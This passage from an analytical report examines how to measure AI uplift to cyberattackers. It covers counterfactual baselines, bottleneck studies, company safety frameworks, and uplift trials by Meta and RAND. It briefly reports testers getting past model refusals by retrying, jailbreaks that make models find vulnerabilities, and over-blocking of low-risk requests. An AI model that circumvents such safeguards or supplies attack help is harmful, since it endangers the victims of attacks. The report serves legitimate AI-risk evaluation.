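For the least skilled attackers, the realistic alternative to AI help may be even easier than searching for instructions, because they can copy scripts that other people have written. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums. They collected 97,895 threads posted between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and analysed about 3,200 by hand. Low-skilled users found little use for AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts.

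Hughes and colleagues also found that newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge they picked up. This is another reason to doubt that a model's answers alone would turn many beginners into attackers.

The study supports the counterfactual argument, with some limits. It covers people who post on forums and leaves out government hackers and serious organised crime. Attackers who have found a profitable use for AI may prefer to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues also think the models' safeguards partly explain why AI has had so little effect. If refusals have helped keep AI from being useful to beginners, the finding can't show that refusals are unnecessary.

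### When saved time leads to more attacks

A model can add harm without making anyone more likely to succeed. The table above shows no gain for a practitioner who always succeeds at a simple task. But if the model does the task in a minute instead of an hour, he can use the time saved to attack someone else. Murray and colleagues call this volume uplift. They distinguish it from efficacy uplift, a higher chance of success, and from target uplift, the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims.

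Multiplying each success rate by the number of attempts adds volume uplift to the formula. The following example uses the simple task again, with search as the baseline, and assumes that the practitioners and the expert always succeed. If the model saves everyone enough time to attack two targets instead of one, the extra successes rise from 22.5 to 658.

That is an extreme case, because a simple task is usually only part of an attack. Suppose the task takes a tenth of the attacker's time and the model eliminates it. Each attacker can then make about 1.11 attempts in the time one used to take, and the model adds about 93 successes. This is still four times as many as when the time saved wasn't counted. Both calculations assume that attackers use the saved time for more attacks and don't run out of targets.

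A language model can write phishing messages, which criminals use to trick people into giving up passwords or money, far faster than a person can. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center found no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names.

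Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited the number of attacks. They also mention Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, better writing might not help scammers.

They accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools, and later evidence makes this explanation more plausible. Hughes and colleagues found that by the end of 2025, AI was causing the most disruption in running large numbers of fake accounts and in producing scam emails and other social frauds. Very little of this requires cybersecurity expertise. They also argue that a main obstacle to expanding many criminal businesses is boring administrative work, such as managing customers and cashing out. A model that helped with this work could increase crime while giving answers that would receive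 the lowest complexity rating.

### Finding the steps that hold attackers back

If saved time matters only when a step takes up much of an attacker's effort, it would help to know which steps do. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argue that the main danger of AI in cybersecurity is that it could make steps that used to be slow, expensive or highly skilled much faster, cheaper or easier.

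The researchers chose thirteen very damaging attacks, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated the days of work and direct expenses needed to repeat each phase of each attack, assuming a Google security specialist of median skill did the work without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck.

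The table gives their results. The last column adds a simple calculation of how many more attacks an attacker could afford on a fixed budget if AI made that phase free.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Extra attacks if the phase cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing malware or an exploit) | 9 | 35.9% | 56% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | 24% |
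| Actions on objectives (such as theft or sabotage) | 5 | 17.6% | 21% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | 11% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | 9% |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 3 | 6.4% | 7% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | 3% |

The average for actions on objectives falls to 11% without SolarWinds, so a single case can change these figures a lot. Only one expert made the initial estimates for six of the thirteen attacks, though a second commented on them.

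Reconnaissance is a hard case for the counterfactual argument. Much of it is simple, such as reading a company's public pages to list the people in its finance department. Anyone could do this with a search engine, so a rater would give it a low complexity rating. But doing it for hundreds of companies takes a long time, so a model that does it in minutes can remove a bottleneck even though the request is simple.

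However, these are the bottlenecks of a skilled Google employee. A novice gets stuck wherever they lack the skill to continue, even if an expert would finish that step in an afternoon. Complexity is therefore a better measure than cost shares for questions about novices who can't start, though cost shares suit questions about capable attackers who want to do more.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring whether AI removes a bottleneck by comparing completion times and success rates with and without AI. They also suggest estimating how much skill the user still needs and how easily the model can repeat the task on other targets. When they tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, they judged that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale without giving them breakthrough capabilities. The model is long out of date, but the result shows that a model can be useful to attackers before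 it can do expert work.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda instead ask whether attackers would adopt AI for a given purpose and how much damage would follow. For the likelihood of adoption, they consider how reliably the model does the task, how easy it is to use, and whether it cuts costs, allows attacks on many victims at once, or helps attackers avoid detection. For the impact, they consider who the attackers are and whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible or brings in people who couldn't attack before.

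Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 ordinary technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask during a break-in, such as how to search a running Linux system for secret keys. They phrased the questions neutrally and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with between 90% and 99% of the questions but answered only 33% to 55% correctly. Despite the high compliance, they rated the risk as moderate because the help sped up known techniques, was usable only with existing technical knowledge and didn't allow attacks on a much larger scale.

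This is close to the counterfactual argument for simple requests, but it depends on how good the models are. Lukošiūtė and Swanda say they might worry more about help to novices if a model without safeguards answered far more accurately. Models have improved greatly since their test, so the accuracy figures from that test no longer support a moderate rating.

The two approaches would probably treat the finance department request differently. Rodriguez and colleagues would ask how much of the attack's cost the model removes. Lukošiūtė and Swanda would expect attackers to adopt the help because it is cheap and works on many targets, but would rate its impact lower because it creates no new kind of attack. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the nine risk models, Murray, Barrett and colleagues prefer to estimate the likelihood of each step rather than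 its cost. They think likelihood can reveal bottlenecks just as well as cost and may apply to more kinds of risk.

Linder and colleagues object that neither approach addresses individual requests or counts the benefits to defenders. They believe their contribution and complexity ratings capture much of what a bottleneck analysis does. That seems right for steps that are bottlenecks because they need skill, but it is less convincing for tedious work, which gets a low complexity rating however long it takes. The contribution rating can make up for this only if raters count hours of work as well as the number of steps, and Linder and colleagues do tell raters to consider the remaining workload.

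### Who gains, and who does the damage

Few people gain from simple help if nearly everyone who wants to do the task already can. The calculations so far assume that the number of attackers stays the same, but access to a model may also lead more people to try. If 100 more non-experts tried the simple task and succeeded 60% of the time, they would add 60 successes, more than twice the 22.5 from the original thousand people.

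Linder and colleagues say that a small share of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, and that the risk is often concentrated among a few highly capable attackers. If so, extra successes by beginners might not matter much. They support this with a review of research on cyberterrorism, a British government survey of security breaches and a security company's page of statistics.

These are two different claims, and the evidence for them isn't equally good. A survey of victims can show that a few organisations suffer very large losses, but the victims often won't know how skilled their attackers were. Rodriguez and colleagues selected thirteen attacks for severity and classed four of them as espionage by nation states, which gives some support to the claim about skill. But a list of famous attacks can't show what share of all harm skilled attackers cause.

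Even if capable attackers do most of the damage, helping them may not account for most of the damage that AI assistance adds. Linder and colleagues describe them as people who can find, adapt or develop their own tools, so they may need expert help least. In the worked example, practitioners and the expert account for only 2.8 of the 64.9 extra successes on the complex task. To cause half of the added harm, each of their successes would have to do about 22 times as much damage as a less skilled person's. That is quite possible if they attack power stations while novices steal from online shops, but a provider would have to estimate the difference.

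"Capable" people also differ in how much they gain from help. The invented expert's success rate rises by 0.10, while each practitioner's rises by 0.30, more than anyone else's. A practitioner knows enough to use an expert-level answer but couldn't have produced it. If real attackers are similar, people just below expert level may gain the most from expert help.

The estimates by Murray and colleagues don't settle whether low-level or high-level attackers gain more from AI. In their models, the AI of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but neither group consistently gained more. Human experts provided estimates for only one scenario. For the others, the researchers had a language model play several experts, and they describe the results as illustrative.

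The forum study offers more direct evidence, at least for ordinary cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues found that the benefits went largely to people who already had skills. These people used AI to check for errors, look up commands and write general-purpose code. They could have done all of this without AI, so it mostly saved them time. Before a provider allows simple requests on the grounds that skilled attackers don't need the help, it should find out how much time those attackers spend on simple work.

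## Choosing what the help is compared with

Linder and colleagues compare simple help with internet search, but someone who gets a refusal could also run a free security tool, ask another company's model, or download a model and strip out its safeguards. Some of these alternatives are much better than a search engine. The provider has to decide which of them to assume the user has.

### Five baselines for the same request

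Suppose a user uploads the source code of a small photo gallery program and asks a model to find a flaw that would let a stranger log in. Nobody has reported such a flaw in the program. The table gives invented probabilities that an apprentice would find one using each alternative. The assumed probability with the provider's model is 0.65.

| Baseline | Chance without the provider's model | Uplift |
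|---|---|---|
| Search without AI | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Search with AI answers | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Public security tools | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Open-weight models | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Other deployed models | 0.60 | 0.05 |

If the provider counts 0.20 or more as high uplift, the request is high-uplift compared with either kind of search or with public tools, but low-uplift compared with other AI models.

Many search engines now place an AI-written answer above their links, so a provider that names "internet search" as its baseline should state whether the baseline includes those answers. Public security tools include scanners, which check systems for known weaknesses, and fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs to find ones that make it fail. Other deployed models run on their developers' servers with safeguards. Users can run open-weight models on computers they control and can often remove the safeguards.

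An attacker can pick whichever alternative works best, so a realistic estimate would be:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the best alternative the person can actually use

That gives 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05 here. But some people may not be able to use the best alternative in the table. A novice may not know how to set up a fuzzer, and a rival company may have banned a known criminal from its model.

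Other companies' refusals also affect the uplift. If the rival model has a 0.60 chance of finding the flaw but declines half of such requests, the user's chance with it is 0.30. The open-weight model, at 0.55, is then the best alternative, and the uplift is 0.10 instead of 0.05. For someone who can't run an open-weight model, the uplift is 0.35. A provider that looks only at what rival models can do will underestimate its own model's uplift, though by less if users can get past a refusal by asking again.

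A search baseline can be surprisingly hard to beat. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with a little scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks better with an unreleased model than with a traditional search engine. In the chemical part, experts rated 69% of the sampled conversations as expert-level or better, but the plans made with the model did not meet the study's test for material uplift. The test required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the rating scale for both new and revised plans, and only the radiological plans passed.

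Nobody carried out the plans, and the results may not apply to hacking, where an agent can run the commands itself. Still, the study is a reason not to treat an expert-level answer as proof of a large uplift.

### Anthropic's rule for finding vulnerabilities

For vulnerability finding, Anthropic uses other AI models as the baseline for Fable 5. It aims to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. If other models or tools can already identify the flaws, Anthropic treats the work as low-risk and expects to allow many of those requests.

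Anthropic reasons that if many models can find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 does little to stop attackers and takes away a defender's chance to fix it. But if only Fable 5 could reliably find the flaw, a successful jailbreak would give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic also cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly.

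The comparison with other models applies only to finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also blocks automatic exploit generation and malware writing, even when other models could produce the same thing. It refuses requests for simple malware even if a search would turn up something similar. So Anthropic hasn't adopted the counterfactual argument as a general principle.

Anthropic also aims to block, "out of caution", the very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top security experts can identify. This is close to a complexity threshold. It gives the same result as the comparison with other models while those models can't find expert-level flaws, but the two tests will conflict once several other models can. Anthropic's reasoning suggests that it would then allow such requests, though it doesn't state which test takes priority.

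The rule is also hard to apply, because a safety classifier may have to decide whether to block a request before anyone knows what flaw the code contains, let alone which other models could find it. It could use clues, such as whether the program is a student's website or a heavily tested web browser, but it will make mistakes. Anthropic prefers to err towards blocking. It still blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A defender may therefore get a refusal for work that several other models would do.

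"Widely available" is also hard to define. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. The company's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. An ordinary criminal can't get the model, so another company shouldn't count it in the baseline when deciding what to give the public. That would hold even if OpenAI approved thousands more security professionals, because the baseline is meant to represent what an attacker could use.

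### The same discovery in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the effect of a moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component that many Java programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Anthropic imagines that a jailbroken model finds the flaw, and uses its draft severity scale to rate the jailbreak at two dates.

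A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell is rated differently depending on the date, even though the model's behaviour is the same. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021, so it considers the jailbreak more severe at that date. Today the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. Under the draft rules, a gain of zero ends the scoring and puts the jailbreak in the lowest category, "informational".

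Technical complexity falls in this case too, because the person imagined in the rating procedure may use ordinary security tools, and a scanner has made it simple to search for Log4Shell. A provider should therefore date its complexity ratings and recheck them when new tools appear.

A task can have a high complexity rating but low uplift when other AI models can do it and ordinary tools can't. Suppose that finding a certain flaw takes a person with ten years' experience, but five widely available models can also find it. The task is still rated expert, because the rating is based on a person working without AI, but the uplift compared with those five models is close to zero. A policy that restricts expert-level work would restrict this request, while Anthropic's comparison with other models would favour allowing it.

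### Baselines in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies also publish frameworks for deciding what safeguards a whole model needs before release. Some include a baseline, but the wording varies a lot.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people without frontier AI could not cause it using existing tools, such as those available in 2021. The threshold for biological and chemical weapons also uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

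The cybersecurity thresholds don't include a year. A model reaches the High level if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, but the framework doesn't specify when those bottlenecks have to exist. If another company's model has already removed one, a strict reader could argue that a second model can't remove it again. Someone who applied the 2021 date throughout the framework would reject that argument.

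OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity depends only on what the model can do, so a rival's release can't lower the threshold. One way to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model at this level. The threshold may still need updating. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice.

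OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It describes the lowest cyber tier partly as help equivalent to publicly available resources, without giving a date for the comparison. For biological and chemical weapons, however, it keeps the fixed 2021 baseline in the middle tier.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines its thresholds for weaponisation by how much uplift a model provides. Gupta and colleagues, who compared several companies' frameworks, quote Meta's baseline as "textbooks, internet, existing AI". "Existing" most naturally means whatever exists when Meta assesses the model, in which case the baseline changes over time. Meta also compares each new model with similar ones, including other companies' models, but it uses that comparison to anticipate risks and choose tests.

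In their comparison, Gupta and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's phrase "relative to baseline", which doesn't specify whether the baseline changes over time. They cite the framework's 2024 introduction, but the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, so the wording may have changed.

| Company and document | Wording | Fixed or moving? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, test for which risks to track | "existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)" | Fixed, with 2021 as an example |
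| OpenAI, High level for cybersecurity | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | No year, so open to either reading |
| OpenAI, lowest cyber tier in the governance framework | "equivalent to publicly available resources" | Moves, unless OpenAI adds a date |
| Anthropic, vulnerability finding by Fable 5 | "not easily found by other widely available models" | Moves |
| Meta, uplift thresholds | "textbooks, internet, existing AI" | Moves, on the natural reading |
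| Google DeepMind, as quoted by Gupta and colleagues | "relative to baseline" | Unclear from these words |

The Anthropic entry is a rule for requests to one model, while the other entries concern decisions about whole models. OpenAI's wording may change soon. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

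### How quickly open-weight models catch up

A moving baseline that includes open-weight models rises whenever a better one comes out. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. In UK AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

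The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. UK AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks is greater than the headline range.

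Only eight of the 70 short tasks were expert-level, so the comparison is weakest for the work a complexity rule would be most likely to restrict. Two models with equal average scores may also succeed at different tasks. A provider should test the open-weight model on a given kind of request before treating that kind as low-uplift.

The lag may also grow again. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen, and the institute warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match them. A later joint British and American evaluation supports this caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models.

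Safeguards barely reduce how useful these models are to an attacker. Kimi K3 helped with exploit development without refusing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Price can also matter, because a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. For simple work in bulk, a cheap open-weight model could be the better alternative even if it is less capable.

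If the lag is four to seven months, a rule like Anthropic's can go out of date twice a year. A provider that compares its model with the best open-weight models every three months might refuse requests for up to three months after an open model could handle them. With a yearly check, these pointless refusals could last almost a year.

A refusal that works for only four months can still be worthwhile. If open access to a new capability would cause 50 extra successful attacks a month, a four-month delay prevents 200 and a seven-month delay prevents 350. Defenders can also use the time to fix the flaws that attackers would have exploited. UK AISI describes the lag as a short window in which to prepare. The value of refusing therefore depends on what defenders do during the delay, and providers can increase it by giving defenders early access.

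### Whether each release excuses the next

A moving baseline avoids refusals that achieve nothing, but it can also hide a large increase in risk. Suppose novices succeed at an attack 5% of the time with a 2021 search engine, and five companies release models in turn. Each company restricts the help only if its model raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points over what was already available. If each model adds 9 points, no company restricts the help, and the success rate rises to 50%.

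| Release | Success rate with the model | Gain over the best earlier alternative | Gain over search in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Model B | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Model C | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Model D | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Model E | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

With a moving baseline, no company restricts anything, because each model adds only 0.08 to what people already had. Yet novices end up succeeding nine times as often as in 2021. Every company from B onwards would restrict the help if the baseline were fixed at 2021.

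The fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Suppose the other models are already available without restrictions when the last company decides whether to refuse. Under the fixed baseline, refusing 1,000 attackers appears to prevent 400 successes. But those attackers would switch to Model D, so refusing would prevent only 80, and every legitimate user would lose access to the best model. If an open-weight model also reached 0.45, refusing would prevent no successes.

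A moving baseline works better when progress comes in jumps. If Model A had gone straight from 0.05 to 0.45, its developer would have found a gain of 0.40 and restricted the help under either rule. A moving baseline causes problems when models improve in small steps or when companies release at about the same time. Two companies with equally strong new models could each name the other's as the alternative and conclude that their own adds nothing. A provider can prevent this by comparing its model only with those attackers can already use, with their safeguards on unless users can easily remove or bypass them.

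Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a release by another company doesn't change the level of capability at which OpenAI requires safeguards. But if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

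These conditions make it harder to use a rival as an excuse, but they don't rule out a gradual decline in standards. As the least careful developer lowered its standards, a company could lower its own and still remain slightly stricter. Each adjustment might also seem too small to increase the overall risk meaningfully, just as each gain of 0.08 did in the table. OpenAI could guard against this by measuring the increase in overall risk since a fixed date every time it used the clause.

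The two baselines also suit different decisions. A moving baseline suits decisions about whether to refuse a request, because it shows what the refusal would change now. Someone deciding whether a new model is safe to release, or reporting to a government on how much AI has helped attackers, needs the total increase since a fixed date. A provider could record both figures for the same kind of request. In the example, Model E's developer would report a gain of 0.08 over the best alternative and 0.40 over the 2021 baseline.

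For refusals, it may be safest to include only public tools and open-weight models in the moving baseline. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it, but releasing a model's weights is irreversible, as UK AISI points out. Leaving out closed models would also stop their developers from using each other's releases as an excuse to refuse less. Some refusals would be pointless, though, since a closed rival may already give the same help. Closed models could also still affect the baseline indirectly, because others can use their answers to train new models, a practice called distillation. CNA reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts to do this with its models.

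## What trials and real attacks show

Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving people a hacking task and comparing how they do with and without an AI model. These trials can also test the assumption behind a complexity rule, that help with hard work adds more than help with easy work. Reports of real attacks have no comparison group, but they cover things that trials leave out, such as attackers who choose their own victims and continue for weeks.

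### Meta's 2024 study

Meta ran an early trial while safety-testing Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model, and described it in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The volunteers were 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice computer with the help of a search engine, then an hour attacking a different computer of similar difficulty with the help of both a search engine and Llama 3. The researchers divided each attack into phases, such as exploring the network and exploiting a flaw, and counted how many each person completed.

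With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them. No non-expert finished a whole attack in either hour. The phases that the non-experts finished faster with the model wouldn't have taken much longer without it.

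A weakness of the study is that all the volunteers used the model in the second hour, after they had practised on a similar problem. If u is the true effect of the model and p is the effect of working in the second hour, the study measured u + p. If half the volunteers had used the model in the first hour instead, the same comparison would have given u − p for that half, and the average of the two halves would have been u.

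The second hour could also have lowered performance, because Wan and colleagues mention that it ran into some volunteers' scheduled meetings and left them more rushed. Practice might therefore explain some of the non-experts' gain, and time pressure might have hidden a small benefit to the experts. Llama 3 405B is also far behind current models, so the study is now more useful as a lesson in study design than as evidence about risk.

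### RAND's randomised trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a larger trial from RAND, a non-profit research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without. RAND assigned them to the two groups at random, which avoided the problem with Meta's fixed order. The AI group used several leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

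The participants were novices or technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that followed an attack from start to finish. They covered working on a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completing the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
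| Speed with AI, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

RAND describes the estimates of uplift for whole attacks as generally statistically insignificant, and the same is true of the difference in speed. An insignificant result doesn't rule out that the models helped. Suppose half the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group. If roughly half of them completed the easiest chain, chance could move the difference between the groups by up to about 22 percentage points either way. A measured gain of 18 points would then be compatible with no effect or with a true gain of 40 points.

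A trial would need about 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points, which is more people than RAND recruited altogether. The comparison between novices and technical users is even less reliable, because it subtracts one uncertain gain from another. The larger gain for novices fits a pattern RAND calls skill-levelling, in which AI helps weaker performers most, but RAND describes its evidence for this as limited.

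Another problem with the speed figures is that they cover only people who completed a challenge. If AI helped some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would lower the AI group's average speed, and the true speedup would be larger than 2.2 times.

RAND found that refusals also made participants less efficient. Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards working. An attacker using an equally good open-weight model without safeguards might have gained more.

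### Help with the first steps

AI helped RAND's novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, as distinct from "execution" uplift, which would help throughout an attack. RAND thinks the models gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue.

This weakens the argument that simple help adds little. Opening steps are often fairly basic, and a novice who gives up on one never reaches the difficult part. A model that gets more people past the start could increase the number who eventually become capable attackers, even if few of them finish an attack now. The trial didn't follow participants long enough to show whether this happens, but RAND takes the possibility seriously enough to recommend that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers.

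*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in biology. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Yet the AI group got further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models had no safety classifiers, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain why so few people finished.

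Participants in Gupta and colleagues' study only had to write plans, while those in Hong and colleagues' study also had to do the work. Both the AI group and the internet group rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Beginners in a laboratory need steady hands and practice with equipment, which a chatbot can't supply, so a weak result in biology doesn't imply a weak result in cybersecurity.

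### The same challenges with AI agents

In June 2026, RAND published a follow-up study in which it gave AI agents the original challenges. The agents were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands and write programs on a computer. They solved every challenge, including those that almost nobody had finished in the human trial, and took less than an hour on each. Using the models cost less than $20 in total.

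The researchers gave the agents simple instructions that showed no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in only when a program got stuck. RAND concludes from this that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that non-experts could not in 2025. Having to install it may still deter some people, but a chatbot can explain how to do it.

This conclusion is plausible, but RAND inferred it from how little the researchers had to do. The follow-up did not test a new group of novices, and a real beginner might write worse instructions or fail to notice that a program had stopped. Solving each challenge also doesn't show how often an agent would succeed over many attempts.

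In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target. RAND presents this as a new risk, since agents might exploit systems that an earlier attacker has already broken into. It also means that at least one attempt was easier than an attack on a fresh system.

The biggest limitation is that nobody defended the targets. A real company might notice the intrusion and disconnect the computer. RAND says future tests need active defenders because agents are now too good for the simpler settings, and UK AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview has completed both of the institute's simulated networks. Tests that cover only attacks also leave out what the same agents can do for defenders, such as finding and fixing the flaws first.

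### How the follow-up changes the first trial

The first trial tested only a chatbot's advice, so it doesn't show that AI in general gives attackers little help. Its participants had to understand the advice, try it, describe what went wrong and ask again. A novice could fail at any of these steps even when the advice was good. An agent does most of this itself, so the person's lack of skill matters much less.

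Other research suggests that skill mattered a lot when people had to direct an assistant. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), researchers gave competitors an AI assistant and studied 2,299 chat messages. Many teams had planned to work alongside the assistant but handed it whole tasks under time pressure. Whether that helped depended strongly on expertise, because experts wrote better prompts with more technical detail. RAND's agents, by contrast, solved the challenges without such prompts.

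Between RAND's studies, the models improved and an agent replaced the chatbot, so the follow-up can't separate the effects of the two changes. A trial comparing novices using a 2026 chatbot with novices using a 2026 agent could separate them. It would show providers whether restricting agents is enough or whether they need to restrict chat too.

The first trial is still good evidence about what people could do with the chatbots of 2025, but poor evidence for a policy on current agents. RAND published the trial in May 2026, but the agents in the follow-up show what models could already do by April. A trial that takes four months to run and four more to publish can be out of date by the time a provider reads it.

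### Does uplift rise with complexity?

On RAND's first trial alone, the answer would seem to be no. The largest measured gain was on the easiest chain, but almost everyone failed the harder chains, so nobody could measure a gain there (a floor effect). If nobody completes a chain with or without a model, the measured uplift is zero, even if the model gets people nine-tenths of the way.

The follow-up suggests that the order can reverse once a model can do the hard work. The table below illustrates this with success rates for novices. The figures are invented, except that the chatbot's gain on the easy task matches RAND's estimate of 18 points.

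| Task | Without AI | With a chatbot | Uplift from chatbot | With an agent | Uplift from agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Beyond current agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Uplift from the chatbot falls as the task gets harder, but uplift from the agent rises until the agent can't do the task either. Many novices can already do the easy task, so the gain is largest on tasks that the model can do but the user can't do alone.

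Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers a November 2025 hacking contest in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that this advantage was greatest on challenges of medium difficulty and fell to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

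The contest wasn't a randomised trial, so the teams that brought agents may have been more motivated or more skilled. About 73% of AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human teams. Among teams that solved at least one, the AI advantage fell to 70%, which suggests much of the headline gap came from human teams that solved nothing. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, and its report uses the results to advise companies on hiring.

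The contest also gives mixed evidence on whether AI mainly helps beginners. Hack The Box found that AI made elite teams 4.1 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times for teams overall, but less skilled teams had a larger gain in the number of challenges they solved. RAND found the larger time saving among novices, though that difference could be due to chance.

This evidence partly supports the complexity argument. The rating assumes that the answer is complete and correct, and if it is, uplift should be higher on harder tasks. The trials show that this assumption often failed in 2025, either because the models couldn't do the work or because people couldn't use the answers they got. It fails less often with agents, so complexity is probably a better guide to uplift now than it was when RAND ran its trial.

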